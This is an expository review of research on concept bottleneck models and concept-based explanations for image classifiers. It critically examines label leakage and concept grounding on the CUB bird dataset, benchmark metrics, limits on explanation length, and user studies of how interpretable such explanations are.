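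The 112 labels now work as a code for the species. In principle, eight yes-or-no answers can tell 200 species apart, so 112 are more than enough. A model that recognises a crow can output the crow's code and score 100% on concepts, even if some of the labelled features aren't visible in the photograph.

In October 2026, Saralajew, Poeta, Pastor and Shaker examined the consequences in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They found that the class-level labels match the workers' own labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, so about 20 of the 112 labels differ in a typical photograph. Agreement rose to just 84% when they kept only the pairs that workers marked as definite, about 55% of the total.

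Published models match the class-level labels far more often than the workers do. Koh and colleagues' models got about 97% of them right. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports 96.1% accuracy for concepts and 72.4% for species. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the image.

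This does not quite follow, because workers make mistakes. If a worker overlooks a plainly visible black wing, a model that detects it disagrees with the worker but agrees with the majority. In the audit's appendix, two types of model trained on the per-image labels matched 80% of those labels but 84% of the class-level labels, on which they had not been trained. They may have averaged out the workers' errors or relied on the species. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked a concept as present when the class-level label was "absent". Typical features hidden in the image can explain only the remaining third, or about 6% of all pairs. A model that reported exactly what is visible would therefore probably score above 82%, but nobody knows by how much.

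More direct evidence that models learn the code comes from one model trained on class-level labels. Its rounded concept scores differed from the nearest species' code in only about four of 112 places on average, and that code belonged to the correct species in 70.5% of the images.

### How much the concepts say about the species

Saralajew and colleagues trained three types of classifier on the per-image concept labels, without the photographs, to measure how well the concepts predict species. The best, a small neural network, identified the species in 37.5% of test images, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Many published bottleneck models exceed 70%, so the recorded concepts do not account for all of their accuracy.

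The researchers treat 37.5% as a reference point, not a ceiling. Cleaner labels might contain more information about the species, and an image model can detect differences of degree, such as how hooked a beak is, that a yes-or-no label leaves out. The classifiers also had only about 24 training images per species. The audit refers to a "band" around 37% but does not give its width, so a model that scores 45% is hard to judge.

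Accuracy above the reference can come from leakage, which is information about the class that the named concepts do not express. This information can bypass the concept scores or be hidden inside them.

### Information that bypasses the scores

Concept embedding models (CEMs) give each concept a whole vector instead of a single number. For concept $j$ in image $x$, the model computes a "present" vector $\mathbf e_j^+$, an "absent" vector $\mathbf e_j^-$ and a probability $p_j$ that the concept is there. It then mixes the two vectors:

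$$\mathbf e_j(x)=p_j(x)\,\mathbf e_j^{+}(x)+\big(1-p_j(x)\big)\,\mathbf e_j^{-}(x).$$

The user sees $p_j$, but the classifier receives $\mathbf e_j$. In the audit, with 112 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, that means 112 numbers for the user and 1,792 for the classifier. Both vectors depend on the image, so the vector for "red wing present" can also carry information about the beak or the background.

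The audit's test for this is to train a linear probe to predict the species from the visible concept scores alone. The bypass gap is the model's own accuracy minus the probe's:

$$\Delta_{\text{bypass}}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{model}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{probe on scores}} .$$

These are the results for a CEM and an ordinary CBM, as percentages of test images with the right species:

| Model and training labels | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Bypass gap |
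|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, per-image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 15.3 |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 1.0 |
| CEM, class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 7.2 |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 3.6 |

A probe on the CEM's internal vectors scored 68.6% with per-image labels and 75.0% with class-level labels, close to the model's own performance. The vectors therefore contain the missing information in a form that a linear probe can extract.

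The CBM's gap of 3.6 points is a rough estimate of the test's error, because an ordinary CBM's classifier receives only the concept scores and so cannot bypass them. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of some dependence on other pathways, but also note that the model's classifier was trained together with the rest of the network and the probe was fitted afterwards. If the test can be off by 3.6 points, the CEM's gap of 7.2 points is only moderate evidence of a bypass. Its gap of 15.3 points with per-image labels is much stronger evidence.

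A common remedy for leakage is to pass only yes-or-no concepts to the classifier. In the table, rounding the CEM's scores with per-image labels lowered the probe's accuracy from 52.2% to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% reference. With class-level labels, rounding made almost no difference, because the combination of yes-or-no values is enough to identify the species. Park uses binary concepts and reports that the model does not leak, but with class-level CUB labels, binary concepts can still encode the species.

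### Class information inside the scores

A concept score can also reveal the species when the classifier uses only these scores. The audit covers four design choices that might allow this: how much of the image each feature spans, whether concepts share features, whether a score depends on the length of the feature vector, and whether the species labels help train the concept scores.

To test the first, Saralajew and colleagues replaced a ResNet50 with BagNets, networks in which each feature depends on a small square patch of the image. They trained each network on class-level concept labels only, froze the concept scores and fitted a linear probe for the species:

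| Area each feature can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The images were 224 pixels wide, so the largest patch covered about 2% of the area. The audit concludes that most of the class information in the ResNet50's scores comes from outside a local patch. It notes that using a different network may change more than the patch size, and that not every combination of the four choices was tested. It presents the sweep as evidence of where the information enters, not as an exact breakdown.

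Another problem is that the correct class-level labels identify the species, so when a network gets more of them wrong, its predictions will usually also contain less information about the species. Part of the fall from 72% to 16% may occur because a nine-pixel patch is too small to show a wing pattern. Repeating the sweep with per-image labels would help separate the two effects, but the audit reports only one such result, 25% for the 33-pixel network.

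Adding species labels to the 33-pixel network's training raised its species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. This is clearer evidence of leakage, because the scores became more informative about the species even though they matched the concept labels less well.

The evidence on the other two choices is weaker. Sharing features between concepts was expected to let in class information, but it lowered species accuracy from 72% to 65% with the ResNet50 and from 43% to 21% with the 33-pixel network. The audit attributes this to its scoring rule, which compares only vector directions and makes concepts at the same location compete.

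A separate experiment removed the influence of vector length from an ordinary CBM. Species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy barely changed. The audit concludes that length carries class information. However, none of the networks in the sweep used length either, and the ResNet50 with shared features still reached 65%. The drop may therefore have more to do with how that particular model was trained.

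### Wing and tail concepts read from the head

With all four choices restricted, the 33-pixel network's scores gave 43% species accuracy with class-level labels and 25% with per-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues place both within the band around 37%. But scores that contain the right amount of information can still come from the wrong part of the bird.

In this network, each concept score comes from a single patch, so one can look up where it came from. The audit measured how often that patch was within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the concept, counting only cases in which the part was visible and the model had correctly predicted the concept:

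| Part named in the concept | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the network relied mostly on the head to predict body, wing and tail concepts. This makes sense because every image of a species has the same labels, so whatever best identifies the species also best predicts each of its concepts, and the head often distinguishes one species from another.

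Per-image labels reduced the problem but did not solve it. Across all concepts, the share of patches near the right part rose only from 42% to 48%. A stricter test measured how often a patch was closer to its own part than to another part with the same attribute, such as the belly rather than the throat when both are white. The rate was 51.9% with class-level labels and 56.9% with per-image labels, where chance is 50%.

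The last test checked whether blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score. Both models in this test were trained on class-level labels. In the 33-pixel network, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, compared with about 0.28 for an unrelated part and about 0.08 for a random area. The head again mattered most. Blurring it lowered the score by 0.755 on average, compared with 0.135 for other parts.

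Blurring the named part lowered the CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, by only 0.034, compared with about 0.031 for blurring an unrelated part. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The audit concludes that someone reading the scores would not learn why the prediction changed.

Part of this contrast could arise because CEM scores are probabilities, which hardly move near 1 even when the evidence behind them changes a lot. If the raw score before conversion falls from 7 to 4, the probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.982. Measuring the drop in raw scores would avoid this. The audit also doesn't report how often random blurring changes the CEM's predictions, so it is unclear how many of the 19.4% depended on the named part.

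Scores that do not depend on the named part are a poor basis for human corrections, though the audit did not test any corrections.

### When leakage is useful

A model that has to recognise reptiles will miss many of them if it uses only the concepts on its list and the list does not include scales. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) starts from this problem and argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs some information from outside the list.

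PartImageNet, a dataset of animals and vehicles, has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, which are parts such as "bird wing". *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier given the true concepts was right about 12% of the time. Models restricted to yes-or-no concepts scored 9–10%, while an ordinary CBM with continuous scores reached 71%. Most of the ordinary CBM's accuracy came from information the concept labels do not contain, but the usual figures would not reveal this because its concept accuracy was 99%.

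Espinosa Zarlenga defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information $I(A;B)$, which measures how much information $A$ contains about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true concept, $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it and $Y$ the class. Task leakage means the representation contains more information about the class than the true concept does, $I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$. Inter-concept leakage means the representation contains more information about another concept $C_j$ than the true concept $C_i$ does, $I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j)$.

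Leakage is benign, on this account, if each representation splits into a part $\bar C_i$, which changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$, such that

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),\qquad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

Here $X$ is the image, $R$ is all the remainders together, and the subscript $-i$ means all concepts except $i$. The first condition requires the remainder to contain all the information about the class that is in the image but not in the concepts. The second requires the correctable part to add as much information about the class as the true concept would.

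To test the idea, Espinosa Zarlenga cut CUB down to 22 concepts. A bottleneck model with minimal leakage identified 47.6% of species, while one with 500 additional unlabelled activations identified 73.3% with almost the same concept AUC (93.7% against 93.9%). Correcting concepts improved such a model only after training included a penalty for getting the class wrong when all the concepts were set to their true values. This model and the low-leakage model shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species, compared with 4.5 for two low-leakage models trained from different random starts.

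These results show that leakage and useful corrections can coexist. They are weaker evidence on whether the concept scores measure the named concepts, because the CUB labels were again copied from the class. A model can then reach a high concept AUC without looking at the named part, and each "true" value it receives as a correction is also a piece of the species code. At least two of the paper's four additional datasets, a 312-concept version of CUB and a set of scene photographs, also have class-level labels.

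The copied labels also explain an apparent contradiction between the two papers. Espinosa Zarlenga describes the 112 CUB concepts as complete by construction, while Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete. The class-level labels are complete because each species has its own code, but the per-image labels for the same concepts identified only 37.5% of species.

The definition of benign leakage also has a gap, because its first condition accepts anything in the image that predicts the class. That includes a reptile's scales, but also shortcuts such as the water behind a duck or a hospital's mark on an x-ray. Espinosa Zarlenga sets these shortcuts aside as a legitimate concern but a general problem of neural networks, although they are the main thing to rule out when deciding whether to trust a model.

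One way to do so is to find out what the additional activations contain. The 22-concept version of CUB suits this test because labels exist for the 90 concepts that were left out. Researchers could train probes to predict those concepts, and backgrounds such as water or branches, image by image from the 500 additional activations. Because a probe can detect information that the model does not use, researchers should also paste the birds onto new backgrounds. If the gain from 47.6% to 73.3% persists, the leaked information is probably about the bird, but if the gain disappears, the model was relying on the background.

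The concept scores should be tested separately. Changing the colour of a wing in the image should change the wing-colour score but not the beak score. Corrections to the scores should use per-image labels, because labels copied from the class can give away the species. Even a model that passes these tests gives only a partial explanation, and users should be told how much it leaves out. When the final classifier is linear, one can add up the contribution of the unlabelled activations to each class score and report it next to the concepts.

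### Whether other measures change the ranking

Accuracy says little about any of this. Tapli and colleagues, whose models classified images with random strings as concepts, got over 85% with terms from Roman law as well. CBM-Bench, published in November 2026, therefore adds five properties for models trained on concept labels:

- **Grounding:** whether the evidence for a concept lies in the right region of the image, and whether the score changes when an edited image swaps one attribute for another.
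- **Leakage:** how much more a predicted concept says about the class than the true concept does.
- **Purity:** whether each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other.
- **Output completeness:** how quickly accuracy falls as the most useful concepts are removed, and recovers as they are put back.
- **Semantic coherence:** whether the regions behind a concept look alike from image to image.

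A separate set of measures covers models that find their own concepts. Alshami and colleagues compared six label-trained models on three datasets. On CUB, the results included these:

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy | Evidence in the marked region | Accuracy curve under deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal CBM | 74% | 72% | 0.260 | 0.114 |
| CEM | 73% | 96% | 0.403 | 0.465 |
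| Stochastic CBM, amortized | 73% | 96% | 0.371 | 0.071 |
| Stochastic CBM, global | 73% | 96% | 0.344 | 0.074 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 72% | 96% | 0.376 | 0.088 |
| Ordinary CBM | 70% | 95% | 0.280 | 0.097 |

The ranking changes with the measure. The model with the highest species accuracy has the lowest concept accuracy and the least evidence in the marked region. The CEM ranks first for evidence in the region and last under deletion, because its predictions depend on many concepts at once. The stochastic and autoregressive models, which pass yes-or-no concepts to the classifier, have higher purity and almost no measured leakage. However, five of the six models are within two points of one another in species accuracy, so ranking them by accuracy separated them only slightly.

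The new rankings are not very stable either. The column for evidence in the marked region depends on Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which pixels influenced a score. With another method, Input×Gradient, the minimal CBM moves from last place to a tie for first. On CUB, the correlation between the two methods' rankings of the six models is −0.03, so the choice of method matters more here than the choice of model. Also, the mask sizes Alshami and colleagues list for CUB are for whole birds. If the grounding measure uses those masks, a wing concept read from the head would count as well grounded.

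The leakage measure has a blind spot on CUB. For each concept, it takes the information that the predicted concept $c_i$ gives about the class $y$, subtracts the information that the true label $c_i^*$ gives, and divides by the total uncertainty $H(y)$ about the class:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I(c_i,y)-I(c_i^{*},y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

A yes-or-no concept can carry at most one bit of information. If the label is copied from the class and half of the species have the concept, the true label already carries the full bit, and a yes-or-no prediction cannot carry more. Its leakage is therefore zero even if the model ignored the named part and recognised the species instead. This makes near-zero leakage almost certain for the yes-or-no models on CUB. The measure also scores each concept separately, so it would not detect a species code spread over all 112 concepts.

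Alshami and colleagues say that the benchmark does not produce a single ranking and advise choosing measures to suit the application. But they also combine leakage, grounding and purity, with equal weights, into an "intervention risk" score, which they describe as a heuristic. On CUB, the leakage term cannot detect copied species codes and the grounding term depends on the attribution method, so a low score is weak evidence that a user's corrections will work as intended.

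## How many concepts a person can use

An explanation can be too long to follow even when its concepts are well learned and its labels are accurate. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that Network Dissection uses all 1,197 Broden concepts, interpretable basis decomposition uses 660, and the CUB bottleneck uses 112. They studied how many concepts people can handle and concluded that the limit is 32.

But those three numbers are vocabulary sizes, and a reader rarely sees a whole vocabulary at once. Network Dissection gives each unit a single label, no matter how many candidates it considers. Limiting the number of concepts in an explanation matters more when the explanation adds up many weighted concepts, such as the bedroom explanation, which uses 37.

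### The human study

The 125 participants rated their knowledge of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average. Most of them saw a photograph, a list of concepts with checkboxes, and the weighted explanations for four scene classes. They ticked the concepts they could see, and the page updated the four scores after every tick. They then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. The page labelled the classes with letters instead of scene names, so participants couldn't choose "bedroom" just because they recognised a bedroom in the photograph.

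Three groups worked with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example photographs that the network had assigned to each class. All four groups worked on the same photographs, half showing homes and hotels and half showing shops, streets and commercial buildings.

| Explanation | People | Images each | Concepts found | Median time per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
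| 8 concepts | 25 | 10 | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 17.4 s | 64.8% ± 23.9 |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 10 | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 27.5 s | 63.2% ± 26.9 |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 5 | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 46.2 s | 63.6% ± 22.2 |
| Example photographs | 25 | 10 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

"Concepts found" is recall, the share of an image's concepts that participants ticked. Accuracy is the share of images for which their answer matched the network's.

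In the second part of the study, participants saw a chart showing that longer explanations reproduce more of the network's predictions, and chose how many concepts they would want. Eight concepts got 28% of the votes, 16 got 33%, 32 got 21% and 64 got 6%, which leaves 12% for the shortest option, four.

### Whether 32 is a limit

No group worked with more than 32 concepts, so the study cannot show that people do worse beyond that number. Accuracy was almost the same with 8 concepts as with 32. The limit of 32 therefore rests on recall and stated preferences, and neither supports 32 in particular. Recall fell most between 8 and 16 concepts. 73% of participants chose 16 concepts or fewer, so a majority vote would support a limit of 16 just as well.

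Recall may also have fallen for reasons other than the length of the list. One of the 32-concept lists includes "ashcan", "pedestal" and "trade name", which are harder to spot than "wall" or "sky". If the shorter lists contained mostly large, common things, part of the drop comes from the added concepts being harder to spot. Comparing recall for the same eight concepts in all three groups would show how much. Participants also spent less time per concept with longer lists, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8. False alarms don't lower recall, so someone who ticked every box would score 100%. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report how often participants ticked concepts that were absent.

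Accuracy could stay level while recall fell because many concepts in a long explanation hardly matter. In the bedroom explanation, the absolute values of the 14 smallest weights add up to 3.3, less than the 4.2 for "bed" alone. A reader who misses several of these concepts will often still choose the right class.

For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues also based accuracy on the class that scored highest given a participant's ticks, regardless of which class the participant chose. The computer added up the scores, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well people would cope with 32 weights on paper. The group with example photographs ticked nothing, so its 60.0% must come from people's own choices. The comparison between concepts and examples is therefore between calculated answers and human judgements.

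The study also used only images on which the explanation matched the network's prediction, so it did not measure the advantage of longer explanations, which match the network on more images. Suppose an explanation with 8 concepts matches the network on 60% of all images and one with 32 concepts matches it on 80%. If readers follow either one correctly 65% of the time, they reach the network's answer through the explanation on 39% of all images with the shorter one and 52% with the longer one. So even if readers are equally accurate on the selected images, the longer explanation could be better in practice.

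### How certain the differences are

The paper does not say what its ± figures measure. They cannot describe single answers, which are either right or wrong and would have a standard deviation of about 48 points at this level of accuracy. They are probably the spread across participants. In that case, the 4.8-point advantage of 8 concepts over example photographs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{23.9^2}{25}+\frac{30.2^2}{25}}\approx 7.7 .$$

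The 95% interval runs from about −10 to +20 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage for concept explanations compared with examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that concept explanations offer "little to no advantage" over examples.

The flat accuracy is also uncertain. The difference in accuracy between 8 and 32 concepts is 1.2 points with a standard error of 5.7, so a real drop of ten points could have gone unnoticed. The evidence that recall falls is stronger. Recall drops by 14.9 points between 8 and 32 concepts with a standard error of about 6.6, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 28 points. Neither the change from 8 to 16 concepts nor the change from 16 to 32 is clearly larger than the noise.

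The group with 32 concepts also saw five images instead of ten because, according to the supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues, the full study "got too long and overwhelming". This is informal evidence that 32 concepts are a burden, and with ten images fatigue might have lowered the group's recall further. But these participants also had less practice, and each saw only one of the two kinds of scene.

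The study had no group without an explanation. Every group did far better than the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, but because the class names were hidden, a person without an explanation could only have guessed. A group that saw the photograph and the four real names, but no explanation, would have shown how well people can predict the network's output from common sense, and therefore how much an explanation adds.

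*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) treats these numbers as settled, citing 32 as a "strict upper bound" and 8 as the number that gave the highest accuracy. It then presents as an advantage of its own method that most of its explanations have at most eight concepts. Short explanations may well be better, but a 1.2-point lead in accuracy is not evidence that they are.

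### What a count leaves out

A person may be able to use more than seven concepts from an explanation, even if working memory holds only about seven items, as the psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956. This limit is a common argument for short explanations, but one item can be a chunk made of several parts. "CIAFBINSA" is nine letters, but only three items to someone who reads it as CIA, FBI and NSA. A list that stays on the screen also does not have to fit in memory.

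Experiments outside computer vision suggest that the kind of complexity matters more than the amount. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people use written rules to work out which meals or medicines would suit fictional aliens. They recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stall on a question. The rules varied in length (2, 5 or 10 lines), in how often they repeated a condition, and in how many new concepts they introduced. A new concept was a combination of conditions that the reader had to work out first.

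Each additional line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, while each new concept added about six. Repetition had no significant effect. People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a new concept had its own name than when the rule spelled out the conditions in place, even though naming the concept shortens the rule. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, which Lage and colleagues attribute to their instructions to put accuracy before speed. In the image study, time similarly rose steeply while accuracy stayed level.

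Lage and colleagues review older research with mixed findings. In a study of house prices, people found longer explanations harder to use for predicting a model's output. Other studies found that larger models are sometimes easier to understand, and that people need fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of a system.

**Grouping** details can help without removing any information. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) taught 99 people rules for classifying flowers, mushrooms and cacti, each described by six attributes. Some explanations grouped details that led to the same result, such as "water or mud", some left out details that made no difference, and some did both. People who saw grouped details later classified new examples more accurately than those who saw the full explanation. Leaving details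 out had no significant effect on accuracy by itself, but people whose explanations did both answered faster. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049), and the smallest group had 15 people.

The bedroom explanation has separate weights for a sofa (−1.3), a chair (−0.8), an armchair (−0.6) and an ottoman (−0.5). Merging them into a single entry for "seats" would shorten the list by three and use a word everyone knows, but it would hide the differences between the four weights.

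Explanations of the same length can differ in how familiar their features are. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, built models on five features to predict which telephone customers would leave and which patients smoked. One version used the five most informative features. The other used the five that people had rated easiest to understand among a larger set of informative features. When participants compared the explanations side by side, they preferred the version with understandable features more often than chance would predict. When they rated the quality of each explanation separately, the difference was not significant. Both measures record opinions, so the study does not show whether people understood the models better.

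**Negative weights** make a list harder to read than its length suggests. In the bedroom explanation, 23 of the 37 weights are negative. Curtains and walls have negative weights even though most bedrooms contain them, so the reader has to accept that a wall counts slightly against "bedroom". A reader who overlooks an object with a negative weight will overestimate how likely the class is. None of the studies here compared explanations with and without negative weights.

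**Ordering** concepts by importance lets people stop reading early. The eight largest weights in the bedroom explanation make up about half of the total absolute weight. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) tested a slider that hides or reveals parts of an explanation by importance. A slider removes the need to choose one number of concepts for everybody. The 24 participants had varying experience of machine learning and birdwatching, and they used mock-up explanations of a bird classifier. Twelve said the slider made explanations less overwhelming, and some participants started with a few items and added more. But participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the slider and the fixed version.

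Sixteen of the 24 participants found the fixed concept explanations confusing, even though these used bars in place of the numerical weights that earlier participants had disliked. The format was partly to blame, because a line through a concept meant that it was absent from the image. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect expertise in machine learning to matter little for spotting concepts but more for preferences, since a developer looking for a fault may accept a longer list. Knowledge of the subject probably matters for both. A birdwatcher can find a "nape" at once, but Panigrahi and colleagues had to give their participants a guide to bird parts.

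The effect of **correctness** can be mistaken for the effect of brevity. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) showed 50 people the concepts that different bottleneck models had found in photographs and asked whether each model had classified the image correctly. A model's average trust score correlated at 0.94 with its precision, the share of displayed concepts that were present in the image, and at 0.63 with its sparsity, the share of concepts the model left out. The reported p-values imply that these correlations were based on only eight models, and the correlation with sparsity was not significant.

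Shorter lists in that paper also tended to be more accurate. On CUB, a model trained on human labels selected about 11 of the 312 attributes per image, and 54% of them were correct. A model that relied on CLIP selected about 51, and 15% were correct. People may trust the first model more because its list is shorter or because it is right more often. Randomly cutting the second model's list to 11 attributes would help separate these explanations, because its precision would stay at about 15%. Trust is also a poor measure of understanding, since people can trust a model that is wrong.

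### Comparing methods that show different numbers of concepts

Suppose method A shows 8 concepts and method B shows 100. B will often reproduce more of the network's predictions, because it has more weights to fit. A will probably do better with human readers. At the pace of the group with 32 concepts, ticking through 100 would take almost two and a half minutes per image. Each method may then score better on one measure, and both results may come from the number of concepts rather than from how the methods choose them.

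The result of a fair comparison can also change with the number of concepts in each explanation. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) measured how faithfully explanations from methods that find their own concepts reflected the network. HU-MCD was more faithful than a related method, MCD, when both used few concepts, but less faithful when they used more. Four other methods barely improved, or got worse on at least one measure, as they found more concepts.

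The number of concepts also matters for bottleneck models, which can classify well even with random strings as concepts if there are enough of them. *VLG-CBM* (2024) found that the accuracy of a model with randomly initialised concepts dropped quickly when it could use only a few. The paper therefore proposes comparing models at the same number of effective concepts,

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_j \mathbf{1}\big[W_{kj}\neq 0\big],$$

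where $K$ is the number of classes and $W_{kj}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $k$. It is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) follows this advice and holds the number near 30 for nearly all the models it compares.

Two models with the same NEC can differ greatly in how many concepts a reader must understand. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a model with an NEC of 5 uses 253 different concepts across the bird species in CUB and 2,343 across the classes of ImageNet. A reader comparing four bird species would see at most about 20 concepts, but would need all 253 to understand the whole model. The paper proposes measuring the average number of concepts needed to account for a chosen share of a single prediction, such as 95%. By this measure, a model can have many small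 weights for a class and still count as needing five concepts.

The limit of 32 concepts in the human study is the length of one checklist shared by four classes. In the practice example, the checklist had 11 concepts, but one class used two of them and another used eight. A paper that cites 32 as the limit on concepts per class or per prediction is therefore applying it to something the study did not measure.

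Explanations cut at an importance threshold can still differ in length. *ConSim* (2025) tests explanations on language models that stand in for human users. Some of the methods it compares produce 500 concepts, so it shows only concepts whose importance exceeds 0.05 for at least one class. The number shown therefore depends on how each method distributes importance across its concepts, and differences in the simulated users' scores may partly reflect the length of the list.

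Reporting results at several explanation lengths is more informative. *AnyBottle* (2026) ranks its concepts and measures accuracy as it adds them, which gives a curve instead of a single figure. Readers can then compare the curves for different methods to see whether one method is better at every length or whether the curves cross, as they did for MCD and HU-MCD. A human study could test each method at 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts. It should use a random sample of images, including those that the shorter explanations get wrong, so that it measures the benefits of longer explanations as well as their drawbacks.

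## Whether concept explanations help people do a task

People may still be unable to do anything with a short list of well-chosen concepts. User studies test usefulness in several ways, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another:

| Outcome | What the participant does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Says whether a group of images has a common theme, or matches a new image to it | Whether the network uses that theme |
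| Naming | Describes the theme in a word or two | Whether the name fits what the network responds to |
| Prediction | Guesses the network's output | Whether the guess came from the explanation or from common sense |
| Bias detection | Says which features the network relies on | Whether people would notice a bias without being asked |
| Correction | Changes or removes concepts to improve the network | Whether anyone's decisions improve |
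| Decision | Does a task with the network's help | Which part of the help made the difference |

### Recognising and naming concepts

Methods that find their own concepts usually show each one as an unnamed set of image regions, so people have to work out what the regions have in common. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, tested how well people could do this with their method, HU-MCD, and two older ones, ACE and MCD. The 41 participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, and had to match the region to its concept. Picking one at random would be right 20% of the time. Participants also marked the concepts they could recognise and described those in one or two words. The researchers measured how similar the descriptions were by converting them into word vectors.

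*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same procedure with 58 participants and its own method in place of HU-MCD. The table gives name similarity first between different people's descriptions of the same concept, which should be high, and then between descriptions of different concepts in the same class, which should be low.

| Study | Method | Regions matched | Concepts recognised | Name similarity |
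|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grobrügge and colleagues | HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 0.49, 0.28 |
| | ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 0.39, 0.29 |
| | MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 0.41, 0.38 |
| Elisha and colleagues | ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52, 0.28 |
| | ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41, 0.34 |
| | MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47, 0.39 |

In both studies, participants recognised more of MCD's concepts than ACE's, though not significantly more, but matched fewer regions to MCD's concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class look alike, so people can recognise each one but can't tell them apart. Descriptions of different MCD concepts were almost as similar as descriptions of the same one, which fits this explanation. A study that measured only recognition could therefore have favoured MCD, even though its concepts were harder to use.

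ConEx's score of 72.1% does not show that ConEx is better than HU-MCD, because neither study tested the two methods side by side and ACE's score differs by 16 points between the studies. The studies used different participants and selected their image classes differently.

The p-values in *ConEx* are also puzzling. Elisha and colleagues report p = 0.028 for the 24-point difference in matching between ACE and MCD. With about 290 answers per method, a difference that large would normally give a p-value far below 0.001, unless the test compared something coarser than individual answers or participants, such as class averages. Grobrügge and colleagues report p = 0.029 for a difference half as large, 12 points, with fewer participants.

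The Segment Anything Model, which both new methods use to cut images into regions, probably accounts for part of their success. It was trained on human-annotated outlines, and Grobrügge and colleagues credit it with making their concepts easier to tell apart. But the network may not use the regions that look natural to people. A method that grouped these regions by colour, without using the network, might also do well on the matching task. Both papers test faithfulness separately by deleting concepts from images and measuring how the network's accuracy changes.

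### Ratings with and without highlighted regions

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) asked people to rate concepts instead of giving answers. Its network gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder and is designed so that each pixel's contribution to a concept can be calculated exactly. For each concept, 38 volunteers saw the ten images that activated it most and rated its interpretability from 1 to 5. Some saw only the images, while others also saw the contributing regions highlighted. The volunteers rated these concepts far higher than individual channels of a similar network without the autoencoder. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average.

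Some of that increase may be a statistical artefact. The paper's plot of the effect covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting. Concepts selected for low scores tend to score higher when other people rate them, even if nothing else has changed. The study divided its volunteers among ten versions of the questionnaire, so only about four people rated each version of a concept. If the true averages varied around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and individual ratings scattered around them by one point, the selected concepts would gain about 0.3 points just from having new raters.

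Highlighting probably helps with simple patterns. One early-layer concept was an upward-facing curve, which is hard to spot in ten whole photographs but easy to see once highlighted. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could measure the effect without the artefact by using half of the raters to select the low-rated concepts and comparing the scores of the other half. Even then, the ratings would not show whether the volunteers had identified the concept correctly, because they did not have to name or use it.

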